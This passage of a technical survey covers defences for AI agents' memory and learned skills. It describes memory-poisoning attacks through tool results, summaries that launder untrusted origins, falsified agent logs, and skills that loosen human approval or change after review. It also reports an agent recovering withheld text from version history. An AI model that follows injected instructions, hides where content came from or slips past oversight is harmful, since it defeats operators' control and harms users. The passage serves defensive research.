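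The links matter because content does not stay where it entered. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding one malicious instruction to one tool result and following an agent through later tasks. The instruction changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the wording for each system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

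They also found that 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved the instruction involved a record the agent had created or rewritten after the original entry. With tuned wording, the share was 37% to 63%. An auditor who knew only the original entry would have missed these copies. Revoking a lesson, which a later section covers, also requires finding them.

A system that knows where its records came from still has to do something with that knowledge. Karunanidhi's product used it to rank search results, so that trusted records came before untrusted ones. Each record's score combined its similarity to the query, s, with a penalty, p, if its source was untrusted. If w is the weight on similarity, an untrusted record u comes before a trusted record t when:

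w·sᵤ − p > w·sₜ, or equivalently sᵤ − sₜ > p/w

At the product's standard setting, an untrusted record could overcome the penalty with a similarity advantage of 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the ranking made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245 with a weight of 0.45, which increased the advantage needed to about 0.54. In a test where most untrusted material was harmless, this change raised accuracy from 32% to 70%.

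The higher penalty also, in effect, banned untrusted material. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved the relevant evidence for none of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. With this penalty, an agent that repairs software would lose much of what it reads in public documentation. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places in the results for untrusted records, but has not built this.

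### What a log of tool calls can reveal

Provenance might also help an operator notice an attack while it is happening. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examined what a monitor can detect if it sees only the agent's tool calls. A memory lookup appears in the log if the agent has to call a tool to make it, but not if the surrounding software places memories in the context window automatically.

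Where lookups are visible, an attack that uses a stored instruction to send data out has to retrieve that instruction before sending the data. Leong found this order in all 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests, which covered 87 configurations. Many runs shared a configuration, so the result is less certain than it would be with 289 independent attacks. No single planned test was large enough to rule out exceptions in up to 10% of cases.

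Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw retrieves memories through a search tool, whereas HERMES loads them automatically at the start of each session. The agent that was easier to poison would therefore also be harder to monitor in this way.

Leong built a detector that looks for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message, but rejected it as a standalone tool because harmless work follows the same order, as when an agent looks up facts before writing an email. The detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the test condition. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, even the lowest of these rates would produce about 2,445 false alarms, and Leong calculates that at most 3.85% of all alarms would be correct.

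Checking the recipient's address did not solve the problem. A rule against unknown recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation, and a combination of both rules still flagged 45%. Leong recommended the detector as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew that advice. The more useful recommendation is that operators log automatic retrieval as a separate event, which existing standards for monitoring software already allow. The log would then show which records an agent had been given, but not which of them were harmful.

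### How a summary erases an untrusted origin

Ding and colleagues observe that provenance is usually the first thing lost when an agent condenses its experience, because one summary without sources replaces many episodes that had them. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls the result *laundering*, since content from an untrusted source then looks like the agent's own knowledge.

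To illustrate the steps, suppose that in the running example the agent had searched the internet for the error message on the night of the crash.

1. It finds a forum post that recommends deleting the lock file. At this point the software still knows that the text came from outside.
2. The agent follows the advice, and the deployment completes.
3. It writes the lesson in its own words. A program that compares the lesson with the post may find no shared phrases and record no link between them.
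4. The store lists the agent as the author.
5. Two weeks later, another team's agent retrieves what appears to be a colleague's tested procedure.

The agent's rewriting was enough to make a stranger's advice look like company practice, even if nobody meant any harm. Memory stores do little to prevent this. In one test in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), researchers wrote an agent's unsafe decisions back into its memory, and the store kept all 356 as current records with no warning attached.

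Louck describes two other ways to lose track of where information came from. A trusted tool may return content it received from outside, and several untrusted records that repeat one claim may look like independent agreement.

The proposed remedy is *origin-bound authority*, which sets a record's permitted uses when the agent stores it. A monitoring program outside the model labels each input by the channel it arrived through, regardless of any claims the input contains about itself. Content from outside cannot be used to justify consequential actions, such as making a payment or changing a setting. The agent's own notes can inform its decisions, while content from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions.

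Anything the agent derives from several inputs inherits the lowest authority among them. If a(x) is the authority of x, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent to trusted, then:

a(new record) ≤ min(a(x₁), …, a(xₙ))

The lesson from the forum therefore stays untrusted however the agent words it. The monitor classifies the summary by its inputs, so it doesn't need to interpret the text. It applies the same rule to tools, so a trusted tool that receives untrusted input produces untrusted output.

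Some outside information is correct and useful, so a system needs a way to raise its authority. Louck lets an agent act on it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, such as an account number, or if the user approves that particular action. Sources count as independent only if separate organisations or departments run them and they do not draw on the same data, so ten copies of the forum post would not count as confirmation.

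### What the machine-checked guarantee covers

Louck supports the design with a mathematical model of an agent's memory and a program that examines every state the model can reach. The model has three places for records, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two confirmations. Untrusted content did not cause a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval in any of the 3,270 reachable states. The program found violations when the rule relied on a record's content or on links that paraphrasing could break, and when the monitor did not fix a record's origin at the time of writing.

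A result for three records alone is weak evidence about a store of thousands, so Louck also had the program check that no single step can break the safety property, starting from any state in which it holds. Louck extends the result to stores of any size by arguing by hand that the steps do not depend on the number of records or sessions. There is no complete machine-checked proof yet.

The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels every input correctly, that the confirming sources are really independent, and that no attacker controls the channel through which the user approves actions. When Louck simulated an attacker who had taken over two independent sources, 67% of the attacks succeeded. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading answers that lead to no consequential action, or memory that several agents share. The lock-file skill did its damage through a shared library, so Louck's proof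 does not cover even the forum version of the story.

Knowing where a lesson came from helps against outsiders, but it has a more basic limit, because it does not show that the lesson is right. In the original version of the story, the lesson came entirely from the company's own deployment software. Its origin was trusted and its label would have been correct, so origin-bound authority would have let the agent use it.

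In Louck's tests with eight models, agents without a defence carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered attacks. Scoring content for trustworthiness stopped the direct attacks but none of the laundered ones. Tracking links between records also stopped the direct attacks, and it cut the success rate of laundered attacks to 47%. Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 attempts of each type, while allowing every legitimate action that had the required confirmations.

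These zeros are less surprising than they look, because Louck designed the benchmark and wrote the versions of the rival defences that it uses, and the monitor in the main test had correct labels from the start. The tests show that the program follows its rule and that the rule blocks these attacks, but not how often a company would label its channels correctly. A smaller test with Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, is more reassuring, because the labels survived even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it.

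The design also takes up users' time. Whenever an agent wanted to act on outside information that lacked two confirmations, the user had to approve the action, even if it was legitimate. In a separate test, removing the route through confirmation kept successful attacks at zero but reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 96% to 77%. The amount of work for users depends on how often two independent sources exist, which Louck has not measured outside the laboratory.

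### Keeping the log and reading it

The storage an audit needs depends mainly on how much of each trace the operator keeps. Louck's log of decisions grows by one short entry at a time, and the operator can periodically compress the older part. The traces behind the entries take up far more space. An operator could save space by keeping full traces only for tasks that led to a stored lesson. An auditor could still check the lesson against its source, but could not search the tasks that produced no lesson for cases that contradict it.

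Traces can also contain customer data, passwords or private messages, and an audit gives the operator a reason to keep them longer. Ding and colleagues point to a conflict between a log that nobody can alter and a person's request to delete their data, and they found no work that resolves it. One compromise would be to delete the trace after a set time but keep a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint could confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but if no copy survives, nobody can check whether the trace supported the lesson. Wang and colleagues also list auditing that protects privacy as an open problem.

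The log itself may also be false. The program that runs an agent's tool calls, called the *harness*, normally writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer. Only one of the 16 computes a checksum over its log, which can reveal later changes but not entries that were false when written. When the researchers made one harness omit or invent entries as it ran, its cryptographic seal still passed the check in all 28 runs.

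Such gaps also occur without any interference. In one set of tests, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved traces that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected malformed replies from the model and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. An auditor who compared a learned skill with such a trace would see an orderly account and have no reason to suspect a gap.

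Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a trace has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 traces, then asked models and people to judge whether altered and intact traces had been changed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered traces and 5% of the intact ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered traces, but also 42% of the intact ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered traces and 10% of the intact ones.

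A second log worked much better. The researchers separately recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and a program compared the two logs. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 intact traces. The researchers had made the alterations themselves, so the detection rate for faults that arise in use may differ. Operators should have a program compare the logs and people examine the discrepancies. Somebody other than the harness's developer should keep the second log. The model's supplier may already have the necessary data, since its stored copy of the calls matched the researchers' log exactly.

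## Testing whether a skill helps before it is reused

A skill with a trusted source and a genuine trace can still be wrong. Testing whether it helps requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill and comparing the results.

### What skills do on average

SkillsBench, a benchmark from 2026, makes this comparison for coding agents. Each task has written instructions, a folder of skills and a script that grades the result. In the fourth edition, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Skills that agents had written for themselves brought no average gain, with a change of 0.0 points in one edition and −1.3 in another. The difference between those editions is too small to matter, since the researcher in one study described below measured an identical set-up twice and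 got results 3.3 points apart.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) examined how much of the gain from human-written skills is real. They read the code behind the tasks and reanalysed 7,554 public attempts at 83 of them. In three tasks, the grading script relied on a requirement or definition that was missing from the instructions but included in the skill. One task requires calculating a distance for an earthquake. The script accepts only answers within 10 metres of a reference value, and only the skill names the map projection used to produce that value. Two other methods gave answers that were off by 325 and 274 kilometres. In another task, the agent has to write spreadsheet formulas, but the script reads only their stored results. When two workbooks with identical formulas were tested, the one with stored results passed all six tests and the one without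 them passed three.

Skills raised the pass rate on these three tasks by an average of 74.6 points. The tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but 18% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain in this data set is still 16.1 points, down from 18.7. Some of what the skills taught was therefore how the script grades. Zhang and Long cannot tell how much, because the skills also contain ordinary guidance and nobody has yet rerun the agents with complete instructions.

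The fourth edition also reported that pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had skills. In the reanalysis, 26 of 83 tasks showed a statistically significant gain and none showed a significant loss. Zhang and Long also calculated that, if skills had no effect, about 328 of the 1,421 pairings of a task with an agent set-up would have scored lower with skills by chance, compared with the 169 that did.

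This does not show that skills are harmless. The benchmark included at most three attempts per condition, so by a rough calculation a task's true loss would have to exceed about 24 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some losses may be real. When the researchers used some attempts to select pairings that did worse with skills, those pairings were still 9.9 points worse with skills in the attempts set aside, though faults that hit several attempts at once could explain part of that. Three attempts are plainly too few to judge a single task. On one clustering task, the same skill files produced a gain of 38 points in one batch of runs and a loss of 28 in the next.

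### Setting up the comparison

The first decision is who runs the test. SkillEvolver, a system that has agents write and revise skills, uses a separate auditor whose context contains nothing from the work of writing the skill. An agent that has just written a skill still has the original trace in its context window and can use it to fill gaps in the text. For example, the agent that wrote the lock-file skill knew that the old process had crashed. An auditor with only the file sees an instruction to delete any lock, which is all that another team's agent will see.

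*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that takes held-out tasks from a developer's own working sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When broken code gets fixed during a session, the tool saves the broken code, the developer's request, the fix, and a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. It then checks that the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. The script must also pass when the fix is applied without its changes to the test files, since a later agent has no reason to write the same tests again.

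Such a check can still be too lenient. In the study that evaluated Cortex, each task about a project convention therefore came with a deliberately bad fix that made the software work but broke the convention. The grading script had to reject this fix. For the lock-file skill, the tester should confirm that the grading script rejects a half-converted database.

Choosing the test tasks matters as much as grading them. Suppose that in 2% of lock errors the process holding the lock is still alive. A random sample of 40 past errors would contain no such case 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and the skill would look flawless. Testers should add such cases deliberately and report the results separately, so they don't distort the estimate of how often the skill helps.

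The software then runs each task several times under both conditions. Cortex alternates between them, so that a slow server or a change in the model affects both alike, and resets the code before every attempt. The two conditions must differ only in the skill, which is hard to arrange. The maintainers of SkillsBench extracted the opening prompts from six attempts with the agent software OpenHands that were supposed to have no skills, and four of the prompts listed 48 skills that come with that software. Agents can also find text that was meant to be withheld. In one of Giampieri's experiments, which replaced the body of a skill with filler, the agent recovered the original text from the project's version history in 6 of 18 attempts at the relevant tasks, including the only two that passed.

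Finally, the tester has to know whether the agent read the skill's instructions. The agent opens them only if the skill's description seems to fit the task, so a skill can be installed throughout a test and never be read. Cortex logs whether the agent read the instructions in each attempt, and it never admits a skill that the agent did not use. If the log is unreadable, Cortex returns no verdict.

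The test results should be stored with the skill, and *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement* proposes an evidence bundle for this. For the lock-file skill, a useful bundle would contain the exact version of the file, the held-out tasks and their grading scripts, every attempt under both conditions, the model and software versions, and the rule used to decide the outcome. Anyone who doubted the decision could then rerun the test.

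### Why the best score admits lucky edits

The simplest rule is to keep a new skill, or a new version of an old one, if it raises the average score. But scores depend partly on luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

Zhang and Long give an example of a skill that has no effect: an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without it. If the agent makes three attempts without the skill, the chance that all three succeed is 34% (0.7³). A rule that drops skills where the agent already does well would drop this one and record a score of 100%, although the agent's true rate is 70%. Averaged over all outcomes, the rule makes the pass rate look about 10 points higher than it is.

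The same illusion appeared in the SkillsBench data. A rule that loaded skills only where the agent scored below 80% without them appeared to add 2.9 points. Shuffling the labels "with skill" and "without skill", which removes any real effect, made the rule appear to add 4.5 points. On attempts not used to decide where to load skills, the rule added 0.1 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Picking whichever condition had scored higher lost 1.6 points on new attempts. Anyone who uses a score to choose a skill therefore needs new attempts to measure how good the choice was.

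An average also doesn't show which tasks changed. An edit that repairs six tasks and breaks five raises the average, so the rule accepts it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage in SkillOpt, an earlier system that makes repeated small edits to a skill and keeps each one that raises the average. With DeepSeek-V4, the accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks that the skill had already solved on OfficeQA, a set of office questions, and 36.5% on the mathematics benchmark LiveMath. They broke only 2.5% in a simulated household.

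### Counting wins against losses

SAGE keeps SkillOpt's method of proposing edits but replaces its rule for accepting them. It runs the old and new versions of a skill on the same tasks. A task counts as a win if only the new version solves it and as a loss if only the old one does. Tasks where both succeed or both fail are ties, which SAGE excludes because they do not help choose between the versions.

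Let w be the number of wins and ℓ the number of losses. If the edit made no difference, each task that is not a tie would be like the toss of a fair coin. The *one-sided sign test* calculates how often luck alone would give at least w wins:

p = Pr[ Bin(w + ℓ, ½) ≥ w ]

Here Bin(n, ½) is the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. A small p, usually one below 5%, means that luck is a poor explanation.

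Suppose a tester tries the lock-file skill on 40 held-out failures. Without the skill, the agent often gives up or asks for help. With it, the agent repairs seven deployments that it could not repair before and ruins one that it used to handle correctly by waiting. The other 32 are ties. If the skill made no difference, each of the eight changed outcomes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Eight tosses have 256 equally likely sequences, of which eight contain seven heads and one contains eight. So p is 9/256, or about 0.035, and the skill passes.

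The test weighs every task equally, so the skill passes even though its one loss is a half-converted database. SAGE can address this with a penalty, λ, which sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss. The coin in the calculation then comes up heads with probability λ/(1 + λ) instead of one half. If a loss counts double, that probability is two thirds, p rises to 0.195, and the skill fails. SAGE can also limit the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

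The table shows the results of applying different rules to several records. The last column applies when an operator tests 20 candidates and divides the 5% threshold among them.

| Wins–losses | p | p if a loss counts double | Higher average | 5% test | 5% shared among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–3 | 0.363 | 0.741 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 7–1 | 0.035 | 0.195 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
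| 8–0 | 0.0039 | 0.039 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 9–0 | 0.0020 | 0.026 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12–1 | 0.0017 | 0.039 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

No penalty of this kind quite suits the lock-file skill, because enough successful restarts would outweigh a ruined database. Cortex has a stricter rule. If the agent passed every attempt at a task without the skill, it must also pass every attempt with it. One failure triggers a second round on that task, and a second failure rules the skill out, however much it helped on other tasks. An operator could apply that rule to cases where a mistake would be serious and the sign test to the rest. Other aspects of the skill's safety need separate checks, which the next section describes.

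Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt on five benchmarks with four models, giving both the same number of proposed edits and the same budget. SAGE's accepted edits broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations and the same number in the other. On LiveMath and OfficeQA, they broke none with any model. Low breakage is weak evidence by itself, because SAGE screens edits for this fault and a method that rejected every edit would also break no tasks.

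SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average, and with DeepSeek-V4 it raised the LiveMath score from 34.2 to 48.8. Comparing task by task accounted for 6.2 points of the average gain, and adding the significance test accounted for the other 2.5. Rejecting more edits therefore led to better skills, probably because each edit builds on the last, so a bad edit that is accepted becomes the starting point for all later ones.

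Despite its results, SAGE still has a weakness because it uses the same validation tasks at every step. The chance of a false acceptance therefore applies to one comparison, not to a whole series of edits. The lock-file skill would have the same problem. If the agent added a check for a live process because it had failed a task, that task would no longer be independent evidence that the new version works. The tester would need other cases with a live process.

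### Many candidates and repeated looks

An agent that learns from every task will propose many skills, and most of them may be useless. If each useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The sign test's actual pass rate for useless skills is slightly below the nominal 5% because the test counts whole tasks. With eight deciding tasks, a useless skill passes 3.5% of the time, but the chance of admitting at least one of the 20 is still 51%.

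The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, 5% becomes 0.25%. Eight wins without a loss are then no longer enough. A candidate needs nine wins without a loss, or twelve wins with one loss. The lock-file skill, with seven wins and one loss, would fail. The stricter threshold can also reject good skills. A skill that wins 90% of its deciding tasks on average will win nine in a row only 39% of the time. Testing on more tasks is usually better than loosening the threshold.

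A related problem is that a tester who checks the results every few tasks and stops as soon as they are good enough has more chances to be misled by luck. *EvoSteer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems through a shared error budget. It trains a model to assemble a team of agents for each task, while another model writes candidate skills from past work. On tasks of the relevant kind, the software starts two extra attempts that are identical at the outset except that one has the candidate skill. Whenever new wins or losses come in, it updates the totals and promotes the skill, retires it or continues testing.

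If α is the total chance of error that the operator will accept, candidate number j at its look number k receives this share:

αⱼₖ = α / [ j(j + 1) · k(k + 1) ]

Half of each share goes to the test for promotion and half to the test for retirement. The series 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) and so on adds up to 1, so the shares never total more than α, however many candidates and looks there are. With α at 5%, the first candidate can be promoted at its first look if p is at most 0.00625, which takes eight wins without a loss. Promotion at the second look takes nine wins without a loss.

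This scheme suits an operator who cannot know in advance how many skills an agent will propose, but it sets a stricter test for later candidates. The twentieth would need 16 wins without a loss to pass at its first look. An operator who planned to test exactly 20 candidates once each would do better to divide the threshold equally among them and require nine wins without a loss from each.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the rule contributes by removing it. Across six benchmarks of the kinds used in training, the full system scored 5.3 points higher than a version with no skills, and 5.2 points higher than a version that admitted a skill after five successes. Counting successes was therefore hardly better than having no skills, probably because a skill can collect five successes on tasks the agent would have solved anyway. In a separate comparison, admitting every candidate raised scores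 by 2.8 points on average but lowered them on a medical and a mathematics benchmark. Skills that had passed the test raised scores by 6.0 points and helped on all six benchmarks.

These results are averages of five runs and are the most direct evidence here that testing skills before admitting them helps. They do not perfectly isolate the test's effect, because the paired attempts also train the model that assembles the team. EvoSteer also lets that model use a candidate skill before testing is finished. This does little harm when the tasks are exam questions, but an operator should confine a candidate like the lock-file skill to a copy of the system until it passes.

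The error budget holds only if the evidence is sound, and Zhang and colleagues show two ways it can fail. In the first, one coin toss decides all eight comparisons, so the result is always eight wins or eight losses. The test then always reaches a verdict, even though the skill has no effect. Eight deployments that crashed on the same night for the same reason are similar, so a tester should count them as one.

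The second mistake is to choose a candidate skill by its results and then report those same results as the test. Suppose an operator tries 20 useless skills on five deciding tasks each and picks one that wins all five. There is a 47% chance that at least one will do so, and its p-value of 0.031 will look significant. The operator has to test the chosen skill again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

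### A gate tested on known answers

A gate may not work, and one way to test it is to give it candidates whose quality the tester already knows. Giampieri did this for Cortex with 29 candidates. Twenty were placebos, which gave sensible advice about matters that made no difference in the project. Five were harmful because they contradicted the project's conventions, and four were known to be good.

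Some candidates were skills, which the agent has to choose to open. Others were notes that Claude Code calls rules, which load automatically when the agent reads a matching file. Cortex first tries a candidate on a few tasks that the agent currently fails, with two attempts per condition. Only candidates that the agent opens or loads, and that show a gain, go on to a fuller test on all the saved tasks.

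| Candidates | Number | Admitted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo skills | 20 | 0 | The agent opened none of them; Cortex refused 12 for this reason and reached no verdict on 8 |
| Harmful skills | 2 | 0 | The agent opened neither, and Cortex refused both for this reason |
| Harmful rules | 3 | 0 | All three loaded, but Cortex reached no verdict |
| Good advice tied to particular files | 2 | 2 | One rule and one skill; both passed |
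| Good skills offered at every step | 2 | 0 | The agent opened neither |

The gate kept out everything useless or harmful, but Giampieri accepts that the experiment did not test whether Cortex can detect harm. The agent had not opened the placebos or the harmful skills, so the gate never had to judge their content. The harmful rules did reach the agent, but harm shows only on a task that the agent would otherwise pass, and the first stage uses tasks that it fails. The agent happened to pass one of those tasks without the rule and fail it with the rule, but Cortex still reached no verdict because no task in that round could have shown a gain.

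It did show why a gate needs to check which skills the agent used. Ten candidates, including both harmful skills, seemed to improve results although the agent had never opened them. For nine of the ten, the apparent improvement came from one attempt at one task. A gate that required only a higher score would have let all ten through this stage.

To test for harm, a tester should run each candidate skill on tasks that the agent already passes and make sure that the skill loads. For the lock-file skill, those tasks are deployments where the agent currently waits for a live process to finish. Cortex's fuller test would include them if a developer had saved such a task. It rejected five candidates in ordinary operation, two of them because they had made a task worse.

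Cortex's results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. In four independent runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on a small artificial project and received scripted corrections whenever it broke one of four conventions. Cortex turned recurring corrections into 26 candidate skills and rules, and admitted 18 of them. On new tasks involving those conventions, the pass rate rose from 21.5% to 76.5%, a gain of 55 points (95% interval: 34 to 74). On ordinary bugs, where there was nothing to learn, the pass rate barely changed.

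Text that an agent writes for itself can therefore help, despite the SkillsBench average. The two results are compatible because Cortex's candidates drew on repeated corrections and had to pass a test, and because Giampieri built the project around conventions that the model tends to break. On a real open-source project, the agent made so few mistakes that Cortex learned nothing. The study also can't show how much of the gain came from the gate, because the version meant to include every rejected candidate had only one to add, and the scoring script had returned no verdict on it.

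In one run, a skill passed its test but did not help on new tasks. Its rules about handling money named five individual files, while the other runs' rules covered a whole folder. The five-file rules loaded on the held-out tasks and passed, but they never loaded in 30 attempts at new money tasks, and the pass rate did not change. Held-out tasks from a narrow range of work cannot show that a skill's conditions are too narrow, just as they could not show that the lock-file skill's condition is too broad.

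### Skills for rare situations

A failure that occurs twice a year produces too little evidence for any of these tests. Even a single sign test at the 5% level needs at least five wins without a loss, which would take two and a half years to collect. Cortex would not propose a skill for such a failure, because it acts only on a correction that has come up three times or a cause behind two failing tasks.

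A rarely used skill can still be useful. When Cortex re-examines text that is already in use, it labels an item "unmeasured" if no test task made the agent use it, and keeps it. Giampieri argues that a skill for a problem that occurs twice a year seems useless until the problem occurs. This argument doesn't justify admitting a new skill untested, because there is not yet any reason to trust it.

The most practical way to test a skill meant for a rare situation is to create that situation. Giampieri cites a study of robots' skills which found that ordinary tasks never tested some safety conditions, such as asking for consent, and proposed designing tasks that would. For a rare lock error, an engineer could recreate the crash in a copy of the system and change one feature at a time: whether the process is alive, whether it is converting a database, and whether it runs on another machine. These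 variants are not independent, so a p-value calculated from them would mean little. Instead, the engineer should require the skill to handle every variant before anyone relies on it.

When a situation is too expensive or too poorly understood to recreate, the operator can store the skill as a suggestion that the agent shows to a person, who decides each time whether to follow it. Each use adds a real case to the evidence for deciding later whether to keep the skill.

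### Tasks without a reliable verifier

All these methods need a way to tell success from failure. SAGE requires a pass or fail result. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graded score would need a different statistic, such as the signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. EvoSteer converts graded scores to pass or fail by counting scores of 0.5 or higher as passes, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a full win while a rise from 0.51 to 0.99 is ignored.

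Some work, such as writing an incident report, may have no score to convert. People can instead compare a result produced with the skill to one produced without it. If they see the two in random order and do not know which is which, the operator can count their preferences as wins and losses in the sign test. Language models can make the same comparisons more cheaply, but they have known biases, such as favouring the answer they see first, so the operator should test them beforehand on pairs that people have already judged.

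The kind of mistake a judge makes matters most. If a skill truly wins 90% of its deciding comparisons and the judge gets one in five wrong at random, the skill will appear to win 74% of them (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and testing on more tasks will still show that it helps. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If the judge favors confident reports, a skill that instructs the agent to report every failure as repaired will keep winning comparisons, and testing on more tasks will only make the wrong result look more certain.

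If no judge is good enough, the operator should not admit the lesson as a procedure that agents carry out automatically. The agent can instead keep it in memory as an observation with its source, for example, that deleting the lock file after a crash once allowed the deployment to complete. An agent that retrieves this note can still check whether another process is running.

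## Checking that a skill is safe and limiting what it may do

A skill can raise an agent's success rate and still be dangerous. The lock-file skill completes more deployments partly because it never waits for another process to finish, so a test that counts completed deployments gives a higher score to the behaviour that ruins the database. An operator therefore needs separate safety checks: reading the skill, running it where it can do no damage, and running it with the memory and other skills the agent will have at work.

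### Reading the text and the code

A reviewer can begin by listing everything the skill changes and asking what else depends on each item. The lock-file skill deletes a file and starts a process. Lock files exist to hold back other processes, so a reviewer who asks what else depends on the deleted file will find the fault.

Most automatic scanners look instead for signs that the author meant harm. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scored 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces separately for malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill's powers could do. Half of the skills could run operating-system commands, 31% could write files, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Only 5.4% looked malicious or suspicious. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 81% showed no sign of malice. The researchers also read in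 full 140 randomly chosen skills that had been judged harmless and found no missed threats.

The lock-file skill is one of the powerful but well-meant ones. The percentages describe marketplace skills, which people published for others to use, so they may not hold for skills that agents write for themselves. But a scanner for bad intent would find even less to flag in a skill that came from honest repair work.

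Reviewers still need to read a skill that lists its own tools. The Agent Skills format lets an author name tools in advance, but the list doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all the others available. Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Badhe and colleagues propose running a skill only where the context permits every tool it declares, which would require a check that the declaration is complete.

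Reviewers should also look for instructions that change how often the agent consults a person. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skill files from public code repositories. About one in 17 contained an instruction that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without approval. In a hand-labelled sample of lines whose wording suggested they might concern oversight, 13.3% loosened it and 36.4% tightened it.

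Scanners for malicious skills vary widely in quality. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The most balanced scanner caught 86.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 620 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. In *SkillGate* (2026), scanners wrongly flagged between 0.7% and 50.4% of 1,500 harmless files, depending on the scanner.

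*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a better result for a scanner called SkillFortify, which caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. But the harmless skills were artificial, and the paper notes that real ones would be a harder test because they routinely run programs and use the network. Simple pattern matching caught all 250, so the more elaborate data-flow analysis added no detections.

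According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, attackers can evade scanners that check a skill only when someone installs it.

A review also covers only the version the reviewer saw. A skill that fetches instructions from a web page can change after its review, as a security firm demonstrated with a harmless test skill (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Changes to other software that a skill relies on can have the same effect. Of the 2,871 marketplace skills that declared such software, 99% named at least one component without fixing its version.

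*Cloak and Detonate* (2026), a paper on malicious skills, describes a partial remedy, which is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the reviewed files and check before every run that the files still match it. The check fails whenever an agent revises its own skill, as it should, because the new version needs a new review. The fingerprint covers only files in the skill's folder, so an operator should copy any outside instructions into the folder before the review, or refuse the skill.

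### Watching what a skill does

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without affecting anything real. *Cloak and Detonate* presents SkillDetonate, a tool that judges a skill by what happens when an agent uses it in a sandbox. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary agent reads the skill and carries it out, including any further instructions that the skill produces along the way. The tool records every file the agent opens or writes, every program it starts and every network connection it makes.
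2. When the agent tries to open a sensitive file, such as one that holds a password, the sandbox supplies a marker in place of the contents.
3. The tool follows that marker through files, programs and the agent's own text.
4. It reports a violation if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list, if the agent writes outside approved folders, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

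On a benchmark of artificial attacks, some disguised, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless skills. On 622 real malicious skills and disguised versions of them, it caught 87.3%. Removing the markers had little effect on detection but raised the false-alarm rate to 16%, because the tool could no longer distinguish a skill that uses a password for its job from one that sends the password elsewhere.

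The 2.0% is three false alarms among 150 harmless test skills. None of these skills came from real use, so the rate could be higher in a company's own library. The table shows results for undisguised skills. The second method simply asks an agent whether the skill is malicious.

| Method | Artificial attacks caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Average time per skill |
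|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's file scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 s |
| Asking an agent | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 s |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 s |

The file scanner did better on the real skills, so it is worth keeping when a sandbox is added as a second check. Two and a half minutes is a tolerable delay for a check that runs once per version.

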